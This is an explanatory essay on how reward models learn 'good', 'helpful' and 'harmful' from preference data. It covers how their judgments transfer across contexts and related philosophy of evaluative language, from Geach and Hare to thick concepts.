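# Do "Good", "Helpful" and "Harmful" Keep Their Meaning When a Reward Model Is Moved to a New Context?

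## What a reward model learns from human judgments

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt, with a higher score meaning a better response. Developers train the model on judgments that people, or other AI systems, have made about pairs of responses. They then use its scores to train chatbots, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores matter most for qualities that no program can check. A program can verify the answer to a sum, but whether a story is engaging depends on things like pace, plot and creativity, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

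The judgments come from particular people, who worked on particular prompts under particular instructions. Developers often use the resulting model more widely, so a model trained on ratings of general conversation may score medical answers or replies in another language. Whether what it learned about "good", "helpful" and "harmful" still applies there depends partly on how people use those words and partly on how the model learned from their judgments.

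### From preference pairs to scores

The basic unit of training data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the one judged better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Wang and colleagues instead had three to five raters compare two responses at a time on a scale from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse.

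A reward model starts out as a language model, which converts text into a list of numbers (its hidden representation) and uses that list to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. To make the reward model, developers replace this last step with one that multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩, where x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden representation of the two together and u the list of weights. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built this way from a language model with 72 billion parameters.

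A rater supplies a choice and no number, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores is then the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks y1. Training adjusts the weights, usually throughout the network, to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

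loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a medicine. One response gives the figure, the spacing between doses and the signs of an overdose. The other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. A partly trained reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1 and the logistic function σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the detailed answer 73% of the time. If the rater picks it, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training raises its score relative to the referral's. If the rater picks the referral, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training shifts the scores more strongly in the referral's favor.

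Suppose 100 raters see this pair and 60 of them pick the detailed answer. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The score difference would be the same whether all 100 raters were unsure, or 60 had a hospital in mind and 40 pictured an anonymous stranger.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

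According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the training objective contains the winner of each comparison but not the qualities that decided it, so the model relies on statistical patterns from similar pairs. If raters chose the dose answer for its accuracy, and accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, a model that scores length will fit the labels nearly as well as one that scores accuracy. The model also picks up raters' errors from these patterns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

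### How evaluative words enter the data

A reward model of this kind learns from raters' own understanding of "helpful", because developers put the word into a question instead of programming in a definition. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked raters who were seeking assistance to pick the "more helpful and honest" of two responses. Raters who were trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the "more harmful" one, and the researchers trained the model to score that response lower. They told raters that lying is not helpful, but otherwise mostly let them interpret the words "as they see fit".

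When the researchers reviewed their workforce, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data. On a sample of the pairs, the researchers' own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the resulting public dataset, counts more than 200 models trained on it and says it is unclear how much the data help make models more helpful or harmless. The way a small, mostly US-based group understood the English words "helpful" and "harmful" has therefore influenced many models.

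Ouyang and colleagues left less to intuition by giving raters written definitions. They defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps solve the task, and a harmless output as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. For the training labels, raters had to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, with exceptions only outside high-stakes domains such as medical advice. A useful but risky answer could therefore be judged differently in the two rounds, even though the terms were the same.

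Wang and colleagues give raters even longer guidelines. Raters choose the "better" response mainly by overall helpfulness, then by correctness and then by clarity, and they normally use length only to break ties. Wang and colleagues define a "perfectly helpful" response as, among other things, "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Raters still have to interpret parts of this definition, such as the spirit of a request.

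More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Their agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The figure is this high partly because of how the researchers cleaned the data. They first discarded outlying ratings, then dropped pairs on which the remaining raters still differed widely, reasoning that such tasks were too subjective or that raters had missed something.

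In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model's judgments replaced human labels for harm, and "harmfulness" covered both harm to the user and help with a user's harmful aims. When a model does the judging, an evaluative word such as "harmful" is part of its instructions, and the word's effect depends on what the model learned about it from human text.

### Harm classifiers

A harm classifier, also called a guard model, labels a request or a response as harmful or not. Its training examples are usually single items, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless". The classifier computes a number s for each item and turns it into a probability of harm, p = σ(s). The loss is −ln p for an item labeled "harmful" and −ln(1 − p) for one labeled "harmless". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the same kind of training for models that predict whether an answer is correct.

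The zero point matters for a classifier. A system that blocks everything above a 50% probability of harm allows a response at 40%. Adding 2 to every s raises that probability to about 83%, so the system blocks the response. The same addition would not change any ranking by a reward model. Comparisons also don't show where harm begins, because one reply wins and the other loses whether both are insulting or both are innocent.

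*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that shows an AI judge one response in its context and asks for an absolute verdict, YES or NO, on whether it is harmful. The prompt suggests three grounds for harm: the response is offensive or discriminatory, it aids a dangerous or illegal act, or it gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". On the last ground, a response that only states a maximum dose could count as harmful, but adding a sentence of caution might change the verdict.

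People can also find it hard to judge what counts as harmful. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

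### Uses, and the measurement of accuracy

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers also use reward models to choose among responses without further training. The system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues most often generated 16. Developers can also use the scores to discard weak responses before they train on the rest. Harm classifiers mainly filter training data or live requests and responses. A wrong score gives one user a worse answer when a system is choosing among responses, but in training it can affect the language model's later answers to everyone.

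Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a larger training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the main tool for tone, style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, so a model that orders seven of ten pairs correctly, ties on one and gets two wrong has an accuracy of 75%. Random guessing gives 50% on average. Accuracy near 100% is usually not achievable on ordinary preference data because raters disagree with each other.

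The contractors who labelled the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To test whether the reward models had only learned individual raters' habits, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained on the judgments of four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the judgments of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but the test varied only the raters, who all came from the same team, followed the same instructions and saw the same kinds of prompt.

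A harder test is to move a reward model to a new setting. The setting whose judgments trained the model is its source domain, and the setting where people then use or test it is the target domain. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies zero-shot transfer, in which the model has had no training examples from the target domain. One of its tests applies reward models trained on Wang and colleagues' data to Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, where accuracy can drop substantially. Both datasets are about helpfulness, but they differ in prompts, response style and instructions to raters.

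### One answer in two settings

When a reward model moves between domains, the same detailed answer to the dose question can reach a different reader, such as a nurse using a hospital's internal tool or an anonymous user of a public chatbot. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, discusses a similar case in which a user claims to be a nurse and asks about medications and potential overdoses. If the company deploying the model has stated that the model works with medical teams in intensive care, Claude should be more willing to answer. If the company has asked it to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public, Claude should likely decline.

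A reward model that receives only the question x and the answer y must give the same score r(x, y) in both settings. Adding a description of the setting to the prompt allows the scores to differ, but the model must also have learned how the setting should affect them. Some training sets contain few examples that show this. Wang and colleagues told raters to flag and skip requests for medical advice, whatever the user's purpose, so a question about a dose would probably be unfamiliar to a reward model trained on their data.

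Asking whether "helpful" keeps its meaning between the hospital and the public chatbot runs together three separate questions.

- **Meaning.** Do raters in the two settings mean the same thing by the word? They plausibly do, if both groups take "helpful" to mean roughly that a response serves the needs of the person asking. They would not if one group used it for "polite" or "obedient", which could happen when a questionnaire passes through translation.
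- **Standard.** Do the same criteria decide what counts as helpful? Here the settings differ. A nurse needs the exact figure quickly, while an answer to an unknown member of the public may also have to allow for someone at risk of self-harm. The correct choice between the detailed answer and the referral can therefore reverse, which machine-learning researchers call concept shift.
- **Recognition.** Can the model tell which response meets the standard? Both settings require a correct dose. A model trained on chat might still score a fluent answer with the wrong figure above a terse, correct one full of hospital abbreviations.

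In one test by Bai and colleagues, their reward models strongly favoured a confident, subtly inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections over a response in which the assistant admitted it could not explain them. This happened even though the raters' instructions had asked for honesty. The researchers suspected that the example was unlike the training data, because a person had written it, while the training responses all came from language models.

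Each kind of failure needs a different repair. A difference in meaning requires a better question to raters. A difference in standard requires new judgments or an explicit statement of what the setting requires. A recognition failure may need only more varied examples or a more capable model. Pairwise accuracy can fall in all three cases, so low accuracy does not identify the cause. High accuracy can also mislead if the test omits cases where the two standards conflict. For example, if a test only pairs correct doses with incorrect ones, a model could do equally well in the hospital and on the public chatbot, because both standards favour the correct dose.

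## "Good" and "helpful": one meaning, many standards

The dose example depends on the assumption that hospital raters and raters for a public chatbot can mean the same thing by "helpful" and still approve different answers. Philosophers have long disputed the same assumption about "good". Some think the word has several meanings, and others think that in its most important use it names one quality that all good things share. Discussions usually start with an argument about grammar that Peter Geach published in 1956.

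### An adjective that depends on its noun

In *Good and Evil*, Geach sorts adjectives by the inferences they allow. He calls "red" predicative because "this is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". He calls "big" attributive because "this is a big flea" does not split this way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since a flea is an animal. Geach holds that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

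In one test, an observer sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They could not discover that it is a good car in the same way, with one finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car.

For the same reason, some inferences that work for "red" fail for "good". A red car is a red thing. Every tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke is not necessarily a good human act. Similarly, a good burglar may not be a good person. Geach argues that even when "good" stands alone, the listener has to supply a noun. "Seggie is good" is unclear to someone who does not know whether Seggie is a man, a dog or a Highland stream.

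Geach argues that "good" has the same meaning in "good knife" and "good stomach", even though different traits make each one good. He compares "good" to "square of". The square of 2 is double 2 and the square of 3 is triple 3, so the multiplier changes with the number, but "square of" has one meaning throughout. Squaring corresponds to the meaning of "good", and the multiplier corresponds to the standard, which depends on the kind of thing being judged.

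Whether something is "helpful" also depends on whom it should help and with what, which is often not clear from the noun alone. Instructions for opening a lock may be helpful to a locked-out tenant but useless to someone who wants a stronger lock. A rater therefore has to know the person and their goal to judge whether an answer is helpful.

### Commending and describing

Richard Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) separates the meaning of "good" from the criteria for using it. People use the word to commend things, and this function is the same for strawberries, cars and people. The criteria are the features for which people commend a thing, such as sweetness in a strawberry, and they vary from one kind of thing to another.

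Hare's best-known illustration is a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a phrasebook that gives their word for "good". The islanders apply the word to people who are bold and burly and collect many scalps, while the missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle. If these criteria were the word's meaning, the islanders' word would mean something like "good at collecting scalps", and the missionary would be misusing it by calling a gentle person good. Hare thinks the two sides understand each other and disagree about whom to commend. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a summary of a book by Hare's son, Hare cared throughout his life about whether different cultures and generations can communicate about morals.

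A reward model trained on the islanders' choices would score descriptions of boldness highly. It would do badly on the missionary's choices, even though both sides mean the same thing by "good". How far actual languages have such matching words is a separate, empirical question.

Geach rejects the idea that the basic function of "good" is to commend. Someone who calls a man a good burglar is usually not recommending him. A newspaper report that a cricketer batted on a good wicket describes the pitch, and a person who understands cricket but doesn't care about it could explain what the description means. Geach does accept a looser link between "good" and choice, since a person who wants a knife will normally choose what they think is a good knife.

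The dispute affects how to read a rater's label. A rater who followed Ouyang and colleagues' rule of putting helpfulness first could mark a risky answer as better without wanting anyone to receive it. That label would record how well the answer met a given standard, not whether the rater endorsed it. Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" largely for themselves, so their labels are probably closer to what Hare called commendation.

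### Good for an end

The philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between character and content makes the idea of a constant meaning more exact. A word's character is the rule that fixes what it contributes in each context, and its content is what it contributes in a particular context. "I" has the same character for every English speaker, which is that it refers to whoever is speaking. When Ana says "I am tired", the content of "I" is Ana, and when Ben says it, the content is Ben.

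Stephen Finlay's theory gives a rule of this general kind for "good". In *A "Good" Explanation of Five Puzzles about Reasons*, Finlay (2020) starts from the sentence "Umbrellas are good" and fills in what a speaker normally leaves out, which is that umbrellas are good for people to use for staying dry in the rain. The full claim relates an action, using umbrellas, to an end, staying dry. If someone asks what a painter can depict to suggest rain, the same sentence relates depicting umbrellas to conveying an impression of rain.

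On Finlay's analysis, an action p is good for an end e if it makes the end more likely, given some body of information b:

Pr(e | b and p) > Pr(e | b and not p)

An end here is any possible outcome. It is relevant to a conversation if it is salient or privileged there, usually because the speaker, the listener or the person under discussion wants it. A speaker can state the end after "good", as in "good for staying dry", but can't state the reference of "I" in the same way.

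In the hospital, the end might be that a patient receives the right dose on time. If the detailed answer makes this 95% likely and a referral to a pharmacist makes it 70% likely, the detailed answer is better for that end. On the public chatbot, the end might be that no reader takes an overdose. If this is 99.8% likely with the detailed answer and 99.9% likely with the referral, the referral is better by the same rule.

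Finlay can also explain why calling something good so often works as advice. A 2015 review of Finlay's book *Confusion of Tongues* (2014) gives the example of telling a frustrated library user that the photocopier scans only after a login. The sentence states a fact about the machine, but because the user plainly wants to scan something, it also serves as a recommendation to log in. Finlay thinks evaluative sentences work the same way, so the recommending force that Hare noticed need not be part of the meaning of "good".

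### Goodness as such

Some philosophers object that the most important uses of "good" are not tied to a noun or an end. Someone who says "pleasure is good" does not seem to mean that pleasure is a good specimen of some kind, or that it is useful for something else. Philosophers have written a great deal about this sentence. *On Goodness* (2020) lists some of the questions, such as whether the sentence can be the content of a belief or only expresses approval. It adds that few philosophers since the 1970s have studied "good" with much attention to linguistics, and names Finlay's book as an exception.

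Geach rejects this use. The philosophers he calls Objectivists say that "good" in "pleasure is good" stands for a simple, indefinable quality that is not a natural one like redness. Geach replies that nobody has given a coherent account of what a non-natural quality is, and that a listener cannot work out a special philosophical sense of "good" from a few sample sentences. He finds it equally senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. He says it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted others to worship him as a god.

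This is hard to reconcile with ordinary speech. A person can call a nuclear missile a bad thing while agreeing that it is an excellent missile, and most listeners will understand. Someone who agrees with Geach can supply another noun, for example by taking the remark to mean that building the missile was a bad act. But the noun "missile" did not provide the standard for "bad", so the kind of thing under discussion is not always enough to determine the standard.

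A different response is that "good" is ambiguous between ordinary and moral uses. Laskowski (2014), in *How to Pull a Metaphysical Rabbit out of an End-Relational Semantic Hat*, finds this view suggested in the work of G. E. Moore, Russ Shafer-Landau and Derek Parfit, and reports two arguments against it. Paul Ziff pointed out that a good strawberry is sweet and a good lemon is sour, but a heavy pencil also weighs much less than a heavy car. If this kind of variation made "good" ambiguous, "heavy" and many other adjectives would be ambiguous too. J. L. Mackie added that many languages have a counterpart of "good" with a similar range of moral and non-moral uses, which would be a strange coincidence if the uses were unrelated.

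These arguments support a single meaning, but they do not rule out goodness as such. Laskowski notes that someone who believes in irreducible value could accept Finlay's account of the word. Such a person could hold that some ends become relevant in a conversation because they have an irreducible property of being important.

Finlay's theory has more trouble with things that people value for their own sake. In a review of *Confusion of Tongues*, Chrisman considers the claim that Max ought to live morally for its own sake. As Chrisman reads Finlay, this claim relates living morally to the end of living morally, which makes it trivially true, and the same goes for the claim that Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake. Chrisman's argument concerns "ought", but he believes similar comments apply to "good". Pain raises the probability of pain just as pleasure raises the probability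 of pleasure, so "pain is good for its own sake" would be true by the same reasoning. Chrisman suggests that Finlay might reply that people who reject such sentences are rejecting a preference, not a statement of fact, but he doubts this will work.

The objection is serious for "good" but much less so for "helpful", because an answer can only be helpful for some end. *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness* distinguishes between goodness of a kind, as in a good knife, and what is good for someone or something, as sunlight is good for plants. Helpfulness is closest to being good for someone or something. Even if pleasure is good in some absolute sense, a detailed answer about a dose is helpful only to particular people with particular aims.

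### Combining accuracy, brevity and tact

One answer can serve an end better than another in some respects and worse in others, so the end does not always settle which answer is more helpful. Linguists call an adjective multidimensional if its application depends on several qualities. "Healthy" is a standard example, since it covers the heart, the muscles and freedom from disease. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give "good" as another example, at least for philosophers who think there is more than one basic kind of value.

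Suppose someone submits a short story and asks what is wrong with it. Answer A lists every fault in a few blunt lines. Answer B is longer and kinder but misses some faults. The table scores each answer out of 10 for accuracy, brevity and tact, then combines the scores using two sets of weights. The weights are 60%, 30% and 10% for a professional editor, and 30%, 10% and 60% for a beginners' forum.

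| | Accuracy | Brevity | Tact | Total for the editor | Total for the beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Answer B | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

The editor finds A more helpful and the beginners find B more helpful, though they agree on how accurate, brief and tactful each answer is. A leads by 3 points on both accuracy and brevity, and B leads by 7 on tact. If the weights add up to 1 and tact has weight t, A scores higher overall when 3(1 − t) > 7t, or t < 0.3.

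Weighted sums are only one way to combine qualities, and they make a strong assumption: that a point of accuracy is comparable with a point of tact. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, study what happens without it. They use a result from the theory of voting that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, except in the very simplest cases no procedure for combining voters' preferences meets a short list of plausible conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden put qualities in the place of voters. For the three qualities here, the conditions are as follows:

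- Only the order of the answers on each quality matters. The method ignores how much more accurate one answer is than another and does not compare gains in accuracy with losses of tact.
- The overall ranking covers every pair of answers and is transitive, so if A is at least as helpful as B, and B as C, then A is at least as helpful as C.
- The method works for every possible combination of scores.
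- An answer that is better on every quality is better overall.
- The ranking of two answers depends only on those two, whatever other answers are available.
- No single quality decides every comparison in which it favours one answer.

No method of ranking three or more answers meets all six conditions. If all six applied to "helpful", people could call one answer more helpful than another in some respect, but never more helpful overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most such adjectives, because people easily use them to make overall comparisons, so at least one condition has to be dropped.

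One option is to give up transitivity and prefer whichever of two answers is better on most qualities. Suppose answer X comes first on accuracy, second on brevity and third on tact. Y comes second, third and first, and Z comes third, first and second. X then beats Y on two qualities, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A reward model that gives each answer a single number will get at least one of these pairs wrong, whatever numbers it learns.

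Another option is to rank one answer above another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on one. This leaves A and B unranked, along with most pairs that involve a trade-off. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it is more plausible, for many adjectives, to drop the first condition and allow comparisons of amounts, which makes weighted sums possible again.

The weights then remain open. In D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account, a context rules out some ways of combining the qualities and leaves others admissible. A comparison is determinately true if it holds under every admissible way of combining them. If the forum's purpose allows any weight for tact between 50% and 70%, B is determinately more helpful. If it allows any weight between 20% and 40%, the comparison is vague, and two careful raters may choose differently without either making an obvious mistake. Wang and colleagues dropped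 pairs on which raters differed widely, so they may have removed many vague cases.

The weights can also vary with the kind of thing being judged. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that agility might matter less than speed and endurance to a horse's athleticism, but more to a basketball player's. A learner given only the three scores could not determine which weights to use.

### Sharadin's case against starting with morality

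If values interact in this way, the order in which developers teach them to an AI system may matter. In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) criticizes "Morality First", the strategy of building systems that respond to moral values before building systems that respond to other values, such as humour, prudence or truth. He counts much of RLHF as an example because its developers have typically aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which are all arguably moral virtues. Developers who follow the strategy rarely defend it, so Sharadin reconstructs three premises that would justify it and argues against each.

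The first premise, Importance, is that morality matters more than other kinds of value. Sharadin denies that moral values always outweigh other values. If a slightly disrespectful act might greatly improve the agent's own life, morality need not decide what to do. He also denies that moral failures are always more dangerous than other failures, since a system indifferent to true belief could do great damage. The weaker claim that morality matters more when all else is equal may be true, but it gives little guidance because all else is often not equal.

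The second premise, Transfer, is that methods that work for moral values will also work for other values. This is a claim about reusing methods, so it does not imply that a system with moral sensitivity will automatically acquire a sense of humour. Sharadin doubts even this, because different values depend on different features of the world, much as measuring temperature and air pressure requires different abilities. Some values may also be knowable only through direct experience, as the taste of chocolate seems to be. He also thinks a classifier of moral values would probably be a poor classifier of values in general.

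The third premise, Relation, is that different kinds of value mostly interact by outweighing one another. If so, a developer could teach each kind separately and add the weights later. Sharadin argues that values also change each other's strength. A joke may be funnier when its target is a terrible person and less funny when the target is beloved. Holism is the view that nobody can fully describe one kind of value without the others. Sharadin presents it as a serious option but doesn't try to prove it. If holism is true, any strategy that puts one kind first will have limited success or will distort what the system learns.

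Sharadin concludes that no kind of value should come first, though he admits that teaching all of them at once is far harder. Developers would also have to decide how the system should trade values off, or let users decide, because knowing that a joke is both funny and hurtful does not settle whether to tell it.

The best reply distinguishes the training methods from what the system learns with them. Preference training uses the same loss whether raters judge harm, accuracy or humour, so the methods seem to carry over better than Sharadin expects. A reward model also starts from a language model trained on text about jokes, manners and prudence as well as morality, so moral training does not literally come first. And when raters judge a whole joke, their verdict can reflect how its humour and its cruelty affect each other, so the model can learn something about that interaction even if developers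 have no separate theory of it.

This reply weakens the case against Transfer and part of the case against Relation. But it gives no reason to expect that moral examples alone will teach a model to judge humour, or that interactions the model learned from jokes will hold for medical advice. Sharadin calls his own doubt about Transfer "a kind of armchair bet" and invites evidence.

### What examples from one kind of thing can teach

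Geach's comparison with squaring also shows that a narrow set of examples can fit more than one rule. A learner who sees only that 2 becomes 4 cannot tell squaring from doubling. Seeing that 3 becomes 9 rules out doubling.

Suppose every preference pair compares two kitchen knives, and raters always choose the sharper one. The rules "choose the sharper thing" and "choose the thing that better serves its purpose" make the same prediction for every pair, so they have the same training loss. They give different scores when the model has to judge umbrellas, or practice knives for small children. If the training pairs cover many kinds of object, the first rule fails on some of them, so training favours the second, although a model could also learn a separate list of traits for each kind.

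The general rule is useful only to a learner who knows what each thing is for. As Geach points out, someone who does not know what hygrometers are for does not yet know what a good one is. A language model was probably trained on text saying that hygrometers measure humidity, so a reward model built from it may contain that fact, but training on the knife pairs does not reward using it. "Helpful answer" is harder because answers have different purposes, so the learner has to find out what the person asking wants.

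If the editor chooses answer A over answer B, a learner who knows the scores can infer only that tact has less than 30% of the weight. More pairs from the editor would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show what weights the beginners use. When one answer is better on all three qualities, every setting that values those qualities will prefer it, whatever its weights. Such pairs therefore contain no information about the weights, and a model that learned only from them would have no basis for choosing between the blunt answer and the kind one.

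## Thick concepts: can their application be learned from description alone?

The table comparing two answers about a short story had columns for tact and brevity. A program can measure brevity by counting words, but tact is harder to measure because calling a reply tactful both describes and praises it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could learn to recognise tact, cruelty or courage from descriptive features alone, without understanding why people praise or condemn such things. Their dispute bears on reward models, which receive texts and verdicts but usually no explanations.

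### Thin and thick

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, which Pekka Väyrynen revised in January 2025, contrasts thick concepts such as cruel, generous and tactful with thin ones such as good, bad, right and wrong. Thick concepts combine evaluation with substantial description, whereas thin concepts evaluate with little description. Almost any kind of act can be bad, but an act is selfish only if the agent puts their own interests ahead of other people's.

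Williams held that thick concepts are both world-guided and action-guiding. A concept is world-guided if the facts determine whether it applies, so that competent users largely agree about new cases. It is action-guiding if its application often gives someone a reason to act. "Cruel" is both, since people who see a boy tormenting a cat for fun will agree that he is being cruel, and they have a reason to stop him. Williams thought that thin concepts, such as "good", are action-guiding but not world-guided. Philosophers who believe in objective facts about goodness disagree, because they think the world also determines what is good.

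"Rude" and "lewd" both describe and evaluate, and it is hard to say how the two are connected. In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If she was right, a plain description can be enough to establish an evaluation. But the same reasoning would take us from "this dance is an overt sexual display" to "this dance is lewd", and then to "this dance is bad in some way". Many people accept the description but see nothing bad in the dance. They tend to avoid the word "lewd", but that does not prove the word is false of the dance, just as, in Foot's example, refusing to call dried plums prunes does not change what they are.

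Many evaluative words are neither clearly thin nor clearly thick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports that Samuel Scheffler used words such as "fair", "impartial" and "consent" to raise this problem, and that Williams later agreed that thickness comes in degrees. "Helpful" and "harmful" probably belong in the middle, since they are more descriptive than "good" and "bad" but less descriptive than "tactful" and "cruel". Instructions to judges also contain thicker words. For example, the AI judge's prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes questions about offensive responses and advice that lacks modesty.

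### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell's paper "Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) is the usual source for the claim that description alone is not enough to learn how to apply a thick concept. McDowell argued against Hare and J. L. Mackie, who, as he read them, held that values are not genuine features of the world. On such a view, calling an act cruel combines two separable things, detecting some value-free feature of the act and taking an attitude towards it.

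McDowell asks the reader to imagine a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share its outlook. The outsider might, for instance, have no sense of the sexual morality that gives "chaste" its point. The argument that philosophers have drawn from this passage, known as the disentangling argument, goes as follows:

1. If a thick concept splits into an attitude and a description that fits exactly the same cases, an outsider could master the concept's application by learning the description, without grasping its evaluative point.
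2. An outsider could not master its application in this way.
3. Therefore the concept does not split in this way.

Someone who has mastered the application of a word can apply it correctly to new cases, not just memorised ones, and can recognise their own mistakes with it. An outsider does not have to adopt a community's values to do this. Williams accepted that an anthropologist can learn a community's thick concepts, but thought that the anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" what its members see in them.

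Roberts, in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011), argues that McDowell's own point was broader than the argument now named after him. McDowell was writing about evaluative concepts in general, including thin ones. His explanation of why the outsider would fail is that evaluative concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to share no pattern that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. The cases have in common only that they are all cruel, or all tactful.

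Shapelessness is compatible with supervenience, a principle nearly all philosophers accept, which holds that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. Suppose that ten yes-or-no features describe an act completely, which allows 1,024 different acts. Supervenience requires only that each description has a single verdict. Tossing a coin once for each description would satisfy this requirement, but a learner who had seen 100 of the verdicts would know nothing about the other 924. McDowell thought that moral verdicts, unlike coin tosses, have an order, but one that a person can see only from within the evaluative outlook.

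Examples make the claim easier to believe. Margaret Little lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as ways of being cruel. A spinal tap, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back, also causes pain but is not cruel. Roberts observes that tact can mean slipping out of a conversation unnoticed or staying in it and drawing attention to oneself. It can even require bad manners, such as interrupting a speaker who is about to make an embarrassing blunder, so a learner who equated tact with politeness would get this case wrong.

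### Hare's reply

Hare denied that the outsider must fail. He argued that a description that applies to the same cases as a thick word must be possible, even if English has no separate word for it, because people can use a thick word without its evaluation by putting it in scare quotes or using a certain tone of voice. They can call someone "chaste" and mean only that the person behaves in ways others call chaste. An outsider could learn this neutral concept by noticing how new cases resemble old ones.

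One objection is that a speaker has to understand "chaste" before they can put it in scare quotes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that there might be another way to acquire the neutral concept, such as learning it without ever meeting the community. McDowell's followers reply that the resemblances Hare relies on are themselves evaluative. The disagreement therefore depends on whether shapelessness is true. Its defenders often argue that it explains why the outsider fails, but this cannot persuade Hare because he does not accept that the outsider does.

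### Splitting a concept without a matching description

Other critics agree that the outsider has difficulty but deny that this shows thick concepts are indivisible. In 1992, Simon Blackburn gave the example of a group of people who say "fat" with a sneer. Their use of the word has two separable parts, a description and an expression of contempt. Yet they may not apply it to the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti, because they find him too magnificent to despise. An outsider who had learned that the group sneers only at fat people would not predict this exception.

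Roberts points out that Blackburn's reply works only if nobody could write down all the reasons for making exceptions. If the list were finite and manageable, it could become part of the description. "Fat, and not a great singer, and not…" would then fit exactly the cases the group sneers at, and an outsider could learn it.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) separate the parts differently, arguing that the meaning of a thick word gives only the general type of feature that matters and that evaluation is needed to pick out the specific features. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good, and that certain unnamed features of how it shares things out make any distribution that has them good. An outsider who understands this knows that justice concerns distributions, but cannot tell whether equal shares are just, or shares in proportion to work,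 without knowing which features make a distribution good.

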